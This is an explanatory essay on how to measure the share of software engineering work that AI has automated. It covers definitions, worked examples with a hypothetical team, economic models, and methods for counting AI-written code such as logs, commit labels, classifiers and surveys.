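# Measuring how much programming work AI has automated

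## What software engineers do and where AI enters the work

Software engineers decide what a computer program should do, build it, check that it works, and keep it working for as long as people use it. Writing code, the instructions a computer follows, is the best-known part of the job and the part where language models (AI systems that produce text, including code) were first used. Companies, economists and forecasters now estimate what percentage of software engineering AI does. Their figures for a single workplace can range from near zero to above 90%, largely because some count lines of code while others count tasks, hours or jobs.

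### From request to release

A small software change might begin when customers of an online shop keep asking to choose their delivery day, and the managers ask the engineers to make that possible.

Someone first has to decide what the request means, including whether customers can pick a Sunday and what happens to an order with items from two warehouses. The answers make up the specification, a description of the program's behaviour that is exact enough to build from. The next step is design, which means deciding which parts of the codebase (all the code behind the shop) have to change, where the program will store the chosen date, and how it will pass that date to the courier. An engineer writes the code only after these steps, and a change like this may take a few hundred lines.

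The engineer also writes tests, small automated checks that confirm, for example, that the checkout page refuses a date in the past. When a test fails, the engineer debugs the code by finding the cause and fixing it. Along the way, the engineer saves the work in commits, which are recorded sets of edits with a note on what they do, so that colleagues can inspect or undo them later. Once the commits add up to a working change, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that colleagues review. A reviewer reads it, asks questions and often sends it back for another round. If the reviewer approves, someone merges it. Merged code is code that the team has accepted into the shared codebase it builds on or ships. Release to customers may follow in minutes or weeks.

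Maintenance then goes on for years. The courier changes its system, or someone finds a security hole. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an account of a research paper on AI and software engineering, lists some of the many tasks involved, such as tidying the structure of old code without changing what it does (refactoring), moving millions of lines from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java, and documenting ten-year-old programs. In that account, Armando Solar-Lezama, the paper's senior author, complains that popular accounts reduce all this to "the undergrad programming part", in which someone gives the programmer a specification for a small function to implement.

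The stages of software work rarely run in order. A failing test may reveal a gap in the specification, and the engineer then has to go back to the managers to ask what the software should do. For that reason, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into three layers instead of phases: deciding what to build, executing it (design and implementation), and delivering it (including testing, integration and maintenance). Engineers move between these layers throughout a project.

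### What a coding agent does

A few years ago, AI entered only a small part of the execute layer. The typical tool was autocomplete, which guessed the rest of a line and let the programmer accept it by pressing the Tab key, according to *The massive change in how software is produced* by Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Next came chat, where programmers described a problem in plain language and discussed solutions, and then coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. In May, OpenAI launched its Codex agent, and GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, added an agent to its Copilot tool. Gradient Institute puts the turning point in November 2025, when developers using the new Claude Opus 4.5 model found that Claude Code could fairly reliably build software fit for real use.

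A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a codebase, run programs and tests, and act on the results over many steps. It works in a loop in which the model outputs a command, such as a search of the files for every mention of delivery dates, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a command to run the tests, and it can use any error messages to make the next edit. An autocomplete tool gets no such feedback on whether its suggestion worked. This feedback lets an agent work for hours without a person at the keyboard.

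In the online shop, an engineer could give an agent the whole delivery-date request and get back a finished pull request. OpenAI markets Codex for this kind of work. Its *AI for your engineering team’s most ambitious work* describes agents that plan the change, write the code, run the tests and prepare the pull request, while engineers control what ships. Agents can also comment on other people's pull requests and do a good deal of maintenance, from routine fixes to large migrations. They help less at the very start, because the codebase can't settle questions such as whether the shop should deliver on Sundays. They can still read the code and report which systems a change would touch. This is useful because, according to OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, an accurate plan typically requires deep knowledge of the codebase.

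One team at OpenAI allowed no handwritten code, so its AI-written share (the percentage of code that an AI produced) was 100% by rule. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, the engineers' main job became enabling the agents to do useful work by breaking large goals into small pieces and supplying tools and structure that the agents lacked. Progress was slow at first, and the team blamed the poorly specified environment, not the model. That diagnosis deserves some caution because OpenAI is describing its own product. The case still shows that a team of engineers can stay busy when AI writes all of the code.

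### Where the hours went before agents

For years before AI agents arrived, researchers studied how much of an engineer's week went to writing code, and their answers varied widely. *Today was a Good Day*, a 2019 paper by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, summarised earlier studies in which, as Narayanan and Kapoor quote it, coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time. The paper added 5,971 survey responses from developers at Microsoft, who estimated how they had spent their day.

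Two later surveys are useful for comparison. In *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021) gave the same list of activities to 192 engineers at many different employers, all working from home. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024, when autocomplete was common and agents were not yet on the market.

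| Activity | Meyer and colleagues, typical day | Russo and colleagues, April 2020 | Kumar and colleagues, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Debugging | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8% | 12%, with other communication |
| Email | 10% | 8% | – |
| Testing | 8% | 11% | – |
| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Specification or design | 3% | 5% | 6% |

The three columns differ less than the 9-to-61 range suggests, because much of that range seems to come from different definitions of coding. Kumar and colleagues offered sixteen categories of activity and counted refactoring, debugging, writing tests and setting up the development environment separately, which left little under coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying coding agents with a company's own knowledge, collects evidence based on both narrow and broad definitions. Surveys with fine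 categories put coding at 11% to 16% of the week, but the figure passes 60% when coding includes neighbouring work such as debugging and refactoring.

Xin Xia's research group tracked the activity of 78 professionals at two Chinese companies across applications, instead of asking them to remember it, and found that they spent about 58% of their working time understanding programs. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), a review of research on how people read code, treats this result as confirming earlier work. The 58% overlaps with the percentages in the table, because engineers have to understand code to write, debug and review it. The same hour can therefore count as coding in one study and comprehension in another.

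None of these numbers is very solid, and most rely on memory. Kumar and colleagues heard back from only 8% of the developers they invited, all at one company, during a security drive that may have made the week atypical. Individuals also varied widely. In the survey by Russo and colleagues, the standard deviation for coding was 17 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Some engineers hardly wrote code, while others did little else. Still, if coding really took up most of the week, it would take a strange error to produce estimates of 11% or 17%, and loose definitions of "coding" would be a more likely cause than bad memory.

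Narayanan and Kapoor argue from this evidence that writing code was never the bottleneck, meaning the part of the work that limits total output however fast the other parts become. They conclude that the share of code written by AI is close to useless as a guide to whether engineers will lose their jobs. But agents now do more than write code. Coding, debugging and testing together take up 39% of the day in the Microsoft figures from Meyer and colleagues, and an agent that reads a codebase in minutes also reduces the time people spend understanding it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take on more decisions as it improves, but they expect people to move up to harder ones. They also think teams will keep humans accountable for what they deliver, even where the technology would allow otherwise. The time-use studies can't settle this, because they record how long people spent in meetings,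 for example, but not whether a machine could have made those meetings unnecessary.

### Programmers and developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats programmers and software developers as separate occupations. According to its *Computer Programmers*, programmers turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow, and they test and repair the result. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, part of the government's database of occupations, defines programmers as working from specifications that other people draw up.

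Developers have a wider job than programmers. They analyse what users need, design the software, plan how its pieces fit together and make sure it is maintained. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* states that writing code "is not their primary responsibility", and it counts software engineers, who plan whole systems, as developers. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, programmers are responsible only for the execute layer.

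The Bureau counted 121,200 programmer jobs in 2024 and 1,717,800 developer jobs in 2025, about fourteen times as many. It expects programmer jobs to decline over the coming decade and developer jobs to grow. A headline about disappearing "programmers" may therefore be about only the smaller occupation, whose title matches the everyday word, while most people who write software for a living are classified as developers. However, some developers write all their own code, and the Bureau notes that the two jobs' duties overlap in some businesses.

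### What people want the percentage for

The number of people employed to make software will depend on how much human labour each piece of software still needs and how much more software people buy once it gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor think the increase in purchases could be large enough to raise demand for engineers. Scores for how much of an occupation AI could do or help with don't account for that increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes such scores, and warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that they are not forecasts of employment, productivity or workers replaced. The scores also don't distinguish between AI doing a task for someone and helping them do it. The Bureau's job forecasts assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and it concedes in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the method is unlikely to give reasonable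 results if progress is much faster.

A manager planning a team has the narrower problem of finding out what is holding up the next release. When agents write code faster than colleagues can review it, hiring more people to write code is a waste, and a rising share of AI-written code may only mean that more pull requests are waiting for review. The slowest step also changes over time. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, told the trade publication ShiftMag, in *OpenAI Shares How They’re Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads*, that his team's slowest step was at first generating code, then reviewing it, and now often understanding what users need. The manager therefore needs to measure how long each stage takes, from request to accepted result, and how often the result fails afterwards.

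AI forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up AI research. The laboratories that build language models employ many engineers, and some publish figures for their own code. Gradient Institute reports that Anthropic has put the AI-written share of its merged code above 80%. That share doesn't measure how much faster research has become, because experiments also take time to run. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and seven days to run on the laboratory's computers. If agents cut the programming time to nothing, the experiment takes seven days instead of eight, a speed-up of about 1.14 times. Researchers could gain a good deal more if they had spare computers and used the free day to start other experiments, but they would gain almost nothing if the computers were already running around the clock. Forecasters therefore have to find out what the researchers were waiting for, which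 a count of AI-written lines doesn't show.

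## Deciding what to count and when to call it automated

A hypothetical team of software engineers works a combined 100 hours a week. Before they had coding agents, they merged 1,000 lines of code and closed 50 tickets a week (a ticket is a written request for one piece of work, such as fixing a bug). They still merge 1,000 lines a week to close 50 tickets of the same kind, but AI now writes 600 of those lines. AI also writes 3,000 additional lines a week of tests and small internal tools, which the team didn't have time for before.

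AI completes ten of the 50 tickets, from request to merged code, with no human work except a review of eight of them. Those ten tickets are easy and used to take only 8 of the team's 100 hours, and all the engineers still have their jobs.

| What the team counts | When it counts as automated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | AI wrote the line | 3,600 of 4,000, or 90% |
| Merged lines of the old kind | AI wrote the line | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |
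| Old-style tickets | People did nothing except review | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| Hours the old work used to take | People did nothing except review | 8 of 100, or 8% |
| Old-style tickets | Nobody checked the result | 2 of 50, or 4% |
| Jobs | The job has gone | 0% |

All six figures are correct and describe the same week. Each depends on the choice of unit (what to count), weight (how much each item matters), bar (what AI has to do before an item counts as automated) and task list (which items go into the denominator). The percentage is the total weight of the items that meet the bar, divided by the total weight of all items on the list.

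### Units and weights

The unit counted can be a line of code, a change (pull request), a task, a project or a whole job. AI usually completes a smaller share of bigger units, because a unit counts only if AI completes every part of it. Suppose a ticket has five steps and AI completes each step 80% of the time. If failures are independent, AI completes about a third of such tickets (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Its chance of completing a project of twenty such tickets without human help is close to zero.

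Counting tickets gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a three-day redesign. The invented team gave AI the easy tickets, so AI's share falls from 20% to 8% when the team counts hours instead. Weighting by wages can lower the figure further. If a junior engineer on $50 an hour used to do the ten tickets and the team's average pay is $80, the work AI took over accounts for $400 of an $8,000 weekly wage bill, or 5%. Value to the customer would be the best weight for many purposes, because one short fix to a checkout page may bring in more money than the rest of the month's work. But it is also the hardest to get.

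Weighting tasks by current hours would shrink a task's weight as AI takes it over. The 8 hours date from before the team had agents, and this week the ten tickets take only the time that people spend reviewing them. A team that wants to weight by the earlier hours needs to have recorded them before it adopted agents, or it has to rely on people's memories, as most of the time-use surveys did.

### New work in the denominator

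The team's 60% and 90% differ only because of the 3,000 new lines. A fixed task list covers the work people did before AI, while a growing list also includes work that exists only because AI made it easy to do. Measuring what has happened to the engineers' old work requires the fixed list, but the growing list better describes the code the company now owns and has to maintain.

The growing list is misleading if a reader takes the 90% for the share of old work that has gone. People on this team still write 400 of the 1,000 old-style lines. If AI wrote 30,000 lines of tests and tools a week instead of 3,000, the AI-written share would reach 99%, but the engineers would still write the same 400 lines. The fixed list, by contrast, goes out of date because it leaves out new work such as supervising agents. AI could complete 100% of the list while the engineers worked full weeks on other things.

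Anthropic's figure for its own merged code raises the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits the company's model Claude with more than 80% of that code as of May 2026. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The code not credited to Claude could therefore be up to 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024 (20% of eight). Engineers probably don't type more than they used to, because this remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that the company's tracking missed. But the 80% share isn't enough to work out how much of the old hand-written work has disappeared.

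Some of the added code is new work. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If nobody would otherwise have done this work, the fixes add to the growing list without removing anything from the fixed one. Anthropic's leaders have also said that Claude writes 90% or more of code, counting scripts and experimental code as well as merged code. But when the company polled 130 research staff about their output, it asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which is a fixed list.

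### Who checks the work, and what it costs

The lowest bar for calling programming work automated is that AI typed the code. A higher bar is that a person only reviewed it, and a still higher one is full delegation, with little or no checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI. It calls a step augmented if a person does it with AI and verifies the output, and automated if AI completes it with no direct human involvement.

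In one example, a data scientist has five steps to complete: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. The data scientist asks AI for the report, and AI finds the data and builds the analysis along the way. A person then checks only the report. AI has done three of the five steps (60%) but automated only two (40%), because a step that someone has to check doesn't count as automated. If the data scientist had checked after each step, the automated share would have been zero, even though AI did the same work.

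This difference matters in practice with coding agents. A person reviewed eight of the invented team's ten tickets at the end, so those eight don't count if "automated" means that nobody checks the work. But the agent wrote and tested the code in those tickets without anyone looking, and those steps do count under the definition that Demirer and colleagues use. It can therefore be true of one team both that AI has "automated testing" and that people review everything AI produces.

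Engineers may also skip a check because they trust the agent or are in a hurry. A team can double its rate of full delegation overnight if it stops reading pull requests, so the rate means little without a record of how often the unchecked work later failed.

One more bar is equal quality at a lower cost, and it can undo a result that looked settled. The ten tickets used to cost $400 in junior wages. Suppose a senior engineer on $100 an hour now reviews them, and the AI usage costs $60. If the review takes three hours, the total is $360 and the team saves a little. If it takes four, the total is $460, and the team would do better to give the tickets back to the junior engineer. (This ignores whatever else the junior engineer now does with the free day.)

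Cost can also keep a firm from fully automating a task, even when the technology would allow it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models how firms choose between people, AI and a mixture of both for each task, given the accuracy the task requires. Making an AI system more accurate gets steadily more expensive, and for many tasks the next improvement eventually costs more than the labour it saves, so partial automation is often the cheapest choice. That result depends on what AI costs at the time, so anyone who uses the cost bar has to state the date their answer applies to.

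### What AI could do and what it does

Suppose a trial found that agents could complete 25 of the team's 50 tickets with only a review. Estimated capability would be 50%, even though the team gives agents only 20% of its tickets. Security rules may keep agents out of the payment system, or engineers may not have tried using them on more tickets yet. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on how organisations assign tasks, a measure of exposure to AI doesn't show whether the firm adopts the technology, whether it gives AI the particular task, or whether anyone loses a job.

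The gap between what technology could automate and what has been automated can be very wide. For a well-known 2013 forecast, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to identify occupations that existing technology could fully automate. They chose 37, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen (2016) reported in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that none of the 37 had been completely automated. He concluded that either the experts had picked the wrong occupations or large economic or technical obstacles stood in the way.

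More careful tests have had similar problems. Epoch AI, a research group, describes GDPval as a set of realistic tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts from across the US economy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model matched industry experts on it, yet Epoch saw only muted effects on the economy and blames the test. But slow adoption would have produced the same pattern, and we can't tell from a test score alone which explanation is right.

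### Amodei's ladder

In a February 2026 interview, Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pressed the head of Anthropic on what "almost there" meant for software engineering. Patel, a podcaster, pointed out that compilers already write all the lines of software in a sense. (A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run.) Nobody takes that to mean that programming is automated. Amodei agreed, and set out a series of milestones, using SWE for both software engineering and software engineers:

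- "90% of code is written by the model"
- the model writes all of the code
- models do "90% of the end-to-end SWE tasks", including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos
- "100% of today's SWE tasks are done by the models"
- "90% less demand for SWEs"

Amodei called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had misread his March 2025 forecast about lines of code as a forecast that 90% of engineers would be unnecessary. The unit of the milestones changes from lines to tasks to people. The word "today's" limits the tasks to those engineers do now, and Amodei expects engineers to find new, higher-level work even after models do all of them.

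The hypothetical team could report that it had automated 90% of its code if it counted the new tests and tools, but only 60% if it counted just the old work. By any count, it is far from automating 90% of end-to-end tasks, and demand for its engineers hasn't changed.

Anyone using Amodei's ladder of milestones has to decide whether a task still counts as automated if a person reviews the work, and whether all tasks weigh the same, because he didn't say. If the hardest tenth of tickets takes up half the team's hours, AI could do 90% of the tickets and still leave half the old work for people. The milestones also might not arrive in order. Demand for engineers could fall well before models do all of today's tasks if customers don't want much more software than they have now.

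The steps are also unequal in size. Amodei explained why a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, using farming as the model. When machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so the same number of workers produces ten times the output and employment can even grow. Employment drops steeply only when machines do everything or almost everything. By Amodei's account, then, "90% automated" does not mean that an occupation is nine-tenths of the way to its end.

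Amodei would still bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the farming pattern. AI is improving faster than farm machinery did, it covers a far wider range of mental work, and developers can train each new model to do the work the last one left to people. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a milder emphasis from Amodei, who noted that cheaper products tend to raise demand and that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Both effects could delay the last milestone, if it is reached at all.

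### The job as a set of tasks

Talk of "90% of tasks" assumes that a job can be divided into tasks, and economists have mostly made the same assumption. In their standard model, a job is a set of tasks, and each task goes to whichever of a worker or a machine can do it more cheaply. Better machines take tasks away from workers, but new tasks can create work for them elsewhere, so the effect on employment depends on both.

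Researchers can easily turn the model into a measurement. They take a list of an occupation's tasks, such as the one in the government's O*NET database, have people or an AI system rate each task, and add up the ratings. The model also accounts for cases where a machine takes over part of a job and the person stays employed, which a count of whole jobs would miss.

The usual version treats the tasks as independent, so giving one to AI doesn't affect the others. Demirer and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a person who hands AI several steps in a row checks only the last one. Adding a neighbouring step to the run avoids a check, so it can make sense to give AI a step that, taken alone, a person would do better. If a step in the middle still needs a person, it breaks the run and adds a check.

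The evidence fits the model reasonably well. Demirer and colleagues matched O*NET tasks with published ratings of what AI can do and with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do tasks, so they took it from a business group's descriptions of standard processes and, for whole occupations, had a language model generate it. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs much more often than they would by chance. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, those with the steps scattered used AI for fewer of them. These are correlations, and some rest on an order that a language model guessed, though the researchers checked the guesses against recorded workflows and found substantial agreement. They are enough to show that two jobs with the same percentage of "AI-ready" tasks may differ greatly in how much of the work AI does.

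Jobs can also change without a machine taking over a task. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI that only reduces the loss of context can lead firms to regroup tasks into different jobs. If designers at the online shop start making small code changes themselves because AI explains the codebase to them, the engineers' task list gets shorter. A before-and-after comparison of the engineers' job could count that as automation, even if the designers write every line themselves.

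### Newman's objection

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, an engineer who helped build what became Google Docs, argues that an engineer who finishes a subtask has learned things as well as written code. The engineer may have learned how an old part of the codebase works, found a handy way to test something, or picked up one of twenty small hints that later add up to a change of plan. If a separate agent does the subtask and then loses its memory, what it learned is lost.

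Newman compares two of his own projects. Writely, the first version of Google Docs, took three people about four months, or roughly one person-year. They fixed problems as they came up and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for searching huge volumes of log data, took ten years and a team that grew to dozens of engineers, or roughly 100 person-years. Its engineers had to review a month of faults and find the one change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months rethinking its strategy and then years rebuilding the product around speed. Newman thinks his younger self, who managed Writely well, could never have done this.

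He therefore counts software engineering as fully automated only when AI can handle projects that take 100 person-years. The invented team could hand 49 of its 50 tickets to AI and still not meet this standard.

When Newman wrote, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. He counted roughly sixteen doublings from there to 100 person-years. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 the testing organisation METR had put one of Anthropic's models at 16 hours or more, which is at least three of those doublings. That progress may cast doubt on Newman's dates, but it does less to weaken his objection. The human times in those tests come from engineers who don't know the codebase, so the tests leave out much of the advantage an engineer gains from years on one project.

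The economist Philip Trammell has put numbers on a similar idea, in an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half the time coding and half debugging, and AI takes over all the coding. People debug their own code faster than someone else's, so if debugging AI-written code takes the programmer twice as long, the programmer saves no time. A simple count of tasks would put the saving at half. Trammell's fuller paper, *Workflows and Automation*, adds that workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the rest.

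So the 8 hours of work AI took over from the invented team may not all be time saved. If doing the easy tickets used to teach the engineers things that saved them 5 hours on the hard ones, the team saves only 3 hours, minus the time it spends on review.

Some experimental evidence supports the link between doing and learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers learned something new and a randomly chosen part of the group could use AI. The AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. Those who had handed the work over to the AI did worst. The trial is weaker evidence than the near-direct confirmation Trammell considered it to be, because it measured what people remembered after a short task and did not measure how quickly they could debug a large system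 months later.

The objection is also weaker if AI takes over the later tasks. A programmer who no longer debugs doesn't need the knowledge that coding used to provide, and Trammell expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first. Agents can also leave notes for other agents, although these may not capture a vague suspicion that the whole design is wrong. One reader who does language-model research replied to Second Thoughts that an average project in the field lasts only three or four months. 100 person-years may therefore be the wrong threshold for judging when AI will automate AI research.

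AI completed ten of the team's 50 tickets, and Newman's argument doesn't make that count false. But the argument is a good reason not to restate the 20% as "AI does a fifth of the job", and to check any saving against the whole team's hours over several months.

### When a whole job counts as automated

A job is the largest unit to count, and automation has rarely eliminated one. Bessen traced the occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. His summary says automation eliminated only one of the 270 (the longer paper counts 271), the elevator operator. Other occupations disappeared for different reasons. Fox News reported that 32 were lost to falling demand and another five were made obsolete by technology. Boarding-house keepers lost their customers. Telegraph operators disappeared because people no longer needed telegrams, not because machines began sending them without an operator.

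In the one successful case, the automatic lift dates from 1900, according to Fox News, but Americans took another five decades to get comfortable riding without an operator. For most of that period, the whole occupation could have been automated but was not.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the census result in arguing that AI won't replace software engineers. It supports their argument less than it seems to, because an occupation counts as automated only if it disappears altogether and automation is the main reason. In Bessen's own example, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, but weaving wouldn't have counted because cheaper cloth sold so well that the number of weavers grew. Farming doesn't count either, because there are still farmers, even though most Americans once lived on farms and very few do now. Software engineering likewise wouldn't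 count as automated if most software engineers lost their jobs but some remained.

The census comparison also stops in 2010, and Bessen allowed that new AI might be able to automate whole jobs. But his history does show that "mostly automated" is different from "completely automated". More sales can mean more jobs if people still do even 2% of the labour in each unit, but not if they do none of it.

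In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, MIT economist David Autor (2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on job titles. He imagines that everyone stays home from work and asks, "Would we be missed?" As long as some necessary tasks need people, the answer is yes, and the value of an extra worker rises as the economy grows. Once machines can do every task, people may still have plenty of work, and an occupation could stay in the census for decades, but an extra worker is worth only the computing cost they save.

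To apply the test to the invented team, suppose the engineers all stayed home next week and left their agents running. The two tickets that nobody checks might still get through. Eight more would be finished but waiting for a reviewer, and the other 40 would need an engineer to come back.

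## Counting the code that AI writes

The example of the invented team specified which lines AI wrote, but real teams often don't know. Finished code looks much the same whoever wrote it, and a codebase doesn't show whether AI wrote a line unless a person or tool records it. Companies and researchers therefore rely on records kept by coding tools, labels that agents leave on their work, software that estimates authorship from coding style, surveys, and statements by executives. These methods miss different code, which is one reason estimates of AI's share published within months of each other can range from 5% to above 90%.

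### Tool logs

A coding tool can record every line it puts into a file, and the company can later match those lines against its merged code. This is the most direct method, but it needs rules for counting AI-written code that engineers later edit. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for the online shop's delivery-date feature, and an engineer rewrites 30 of them before merging. The AI-written share is 100% if the company counts what the agent inserted, and 70% if it counts only the lines merged unchanged.

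Logs also cover only the tools they are connected to. If an engineer copies code from a chatbot in a web browser, the company will probably count it as human-written. The company can also overcount AI-written code, for example when an agent moves 5,000 old lines to a new file and gets credit for writing them.

Anthropic gives more detail on its method than most companies do. Its figure of more than 80% for May 2026 covers lines merged to production (the code its live systems run on), and the company calls it conservative. The remaining lines include automatically generated files, and leaving those out could raise Claude's share noticeably. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and 10 of the others were in such files, Claude's share of the lines written by a person or an AI would be 80 out of 90, or 89%.

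### Labels on commits and pull requests

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, but they can count AI labels on public code. Many agents leave one, either by submitting code from their own account or by adding a line to the commit message that names the AI as co-author.

Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked for these two signs in fifteen large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In the first half of 2026, fewer than 1% of commits had either sign. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports that 4.13% of commits over the same six months had at least one of four kinds of sign, across 5,682 repositories (project folders on GitHub) behind the most heavily used open-source packages. The two counts covered different projects as well as different signs, so the extra signs may explain only part of the gap. Across the 5,682 repositories, the monthly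 rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

These percentages are minimums. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of agents' activity on public GitHub, found agent labels on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to late September. Amplifying lists several reasons why such counts are too low: outsiders can't see private repositories, teams can switch the labels off, and many teams use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one new commit and drop the agent's signature.

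Labels can also distort comparisons between products, because an agent that labels all its work appears much more widely used than an equally popular one that rarely does. In late November, Amplifying (2026) found Claude Code's label on 16.9% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests, more than all other agents combined. Some of that lead may come from Claude Code labeling more of its work, although squash merges remove its labels.

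GitHub can use internal platform data for its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), published in October. Rojas (2026) goes through the numbers in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts a pull request if a detectable agent produced the first draft, however much a person changed afterwards, and it treats the result as a minimum. The report doesn't measure what share of lines of code these pull requests account for. That share could be larger than 40%, because agent-started pull requests more often change several files (87% of them do, against 79% of the rest).

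The agents' share of pull requests seems to have grown from 17% to 40% mainly because agents added many new ones, rather than because they took over those that people used to start. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, which puts the March number at roughly 18 million. If that was 17% of the total, then about 90 million pull requests in March had no detected agent involved. The same calculation for September gives around 160 million, so the rest seem to have grown as well, though some of them surely came from agents that GitHub didn't detect.

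The choice of projects matters at least as much as the method. AI World (2026) examined a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. That is far below GitHub's figure for September. Some of the difference is due to how quickly agents were spreading in those months, but people who maintain a package that thousands of other programs depend on also have good reason to be choosier than someone building an app for themselves.

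### Detecting AI code by its style

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and researchers can train one to recognise AI-written code that has no label. In *Who is using AI to code?*, a study in the journal Science, Daniotti et al. (2026) did this for functions in Python, a popular programming language. (A function is a short, self-contained block of code that does one job.)

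To train the classifier, the researchers first needed code whose origin they could be sure of. For human code, they mainly took functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. For AI code, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did roughly the same thing, so the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write code rather than in what the code does. They used two models because a single model might have carried over traces of the original code.

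On functions it hadn't seen before, the classifier scored 0.96 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning that it rates a random AI function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human function 96% of the time. Daniotti et al. then ran it on 5 million GitHub functions written between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions by US developers. The share was 23% to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, and lower in China and Russia. Among US developers, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%.

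Even a good classifier can give a wrong total. Suppose one catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If the true AI-written share is *s*, the classifier will report

0.9 × *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of human-written code as AI-written and misses 10% of AI-written code. It would estimate the AI share at 5% when the true share is zero, about 30% when it is 29%, and only 81.5% when it is 90%. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them, but the rates change whenever new models write differently. Daniotti et al. found that their classifier still worked on newer models and on code from real conversations with AI, though somewhat less accurately, and that retraining helped. Mixed authorship is harder to correct for, because a function that AI drafted and a person reworked has no correct category.

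The study covers only open-source Python, and its data end before coding agents came into wide use, so the 29% figure is out of date. It is still a useful check on companies' claims. Daniotti et al. point out that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed similar shares for their own code. Google's figure for 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The companies counted different code in different ways, but at least in 2024 their numbers weren't very far from what independent researchers could detect.

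### Surveys and executives' statements

Surveys can reach private companies that publish nothing. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, and 979 of them estimated how much of their 2025 code AI had generated or "significantly assisted". Their average estimate was 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). They expected the share to rise to 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

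The 42% is probably too high for the profession as a whole, because everyone in the survey had used AI at work in the past year. "Significantly assisted" could also include code that a person typed after asking AI for advice. And the average of developers' percentages can differ from the percentage for all their code combined. If one developer writes 100 lines without AI and another writes 900 lines, 90% of them with AI, the average is 45%, but 81% of the code was written with AI.

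Some surveys ask managers, who are further removed from the coding itself. In a survey for New Relic, a company that sells software-monitoring tools, two thirds of 200 US technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. EconoTimes notes that they all worked at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering, and that the question included code AI had "significantly refactored". A manager who answers such a question may be repeating a figure from a log or guessing.

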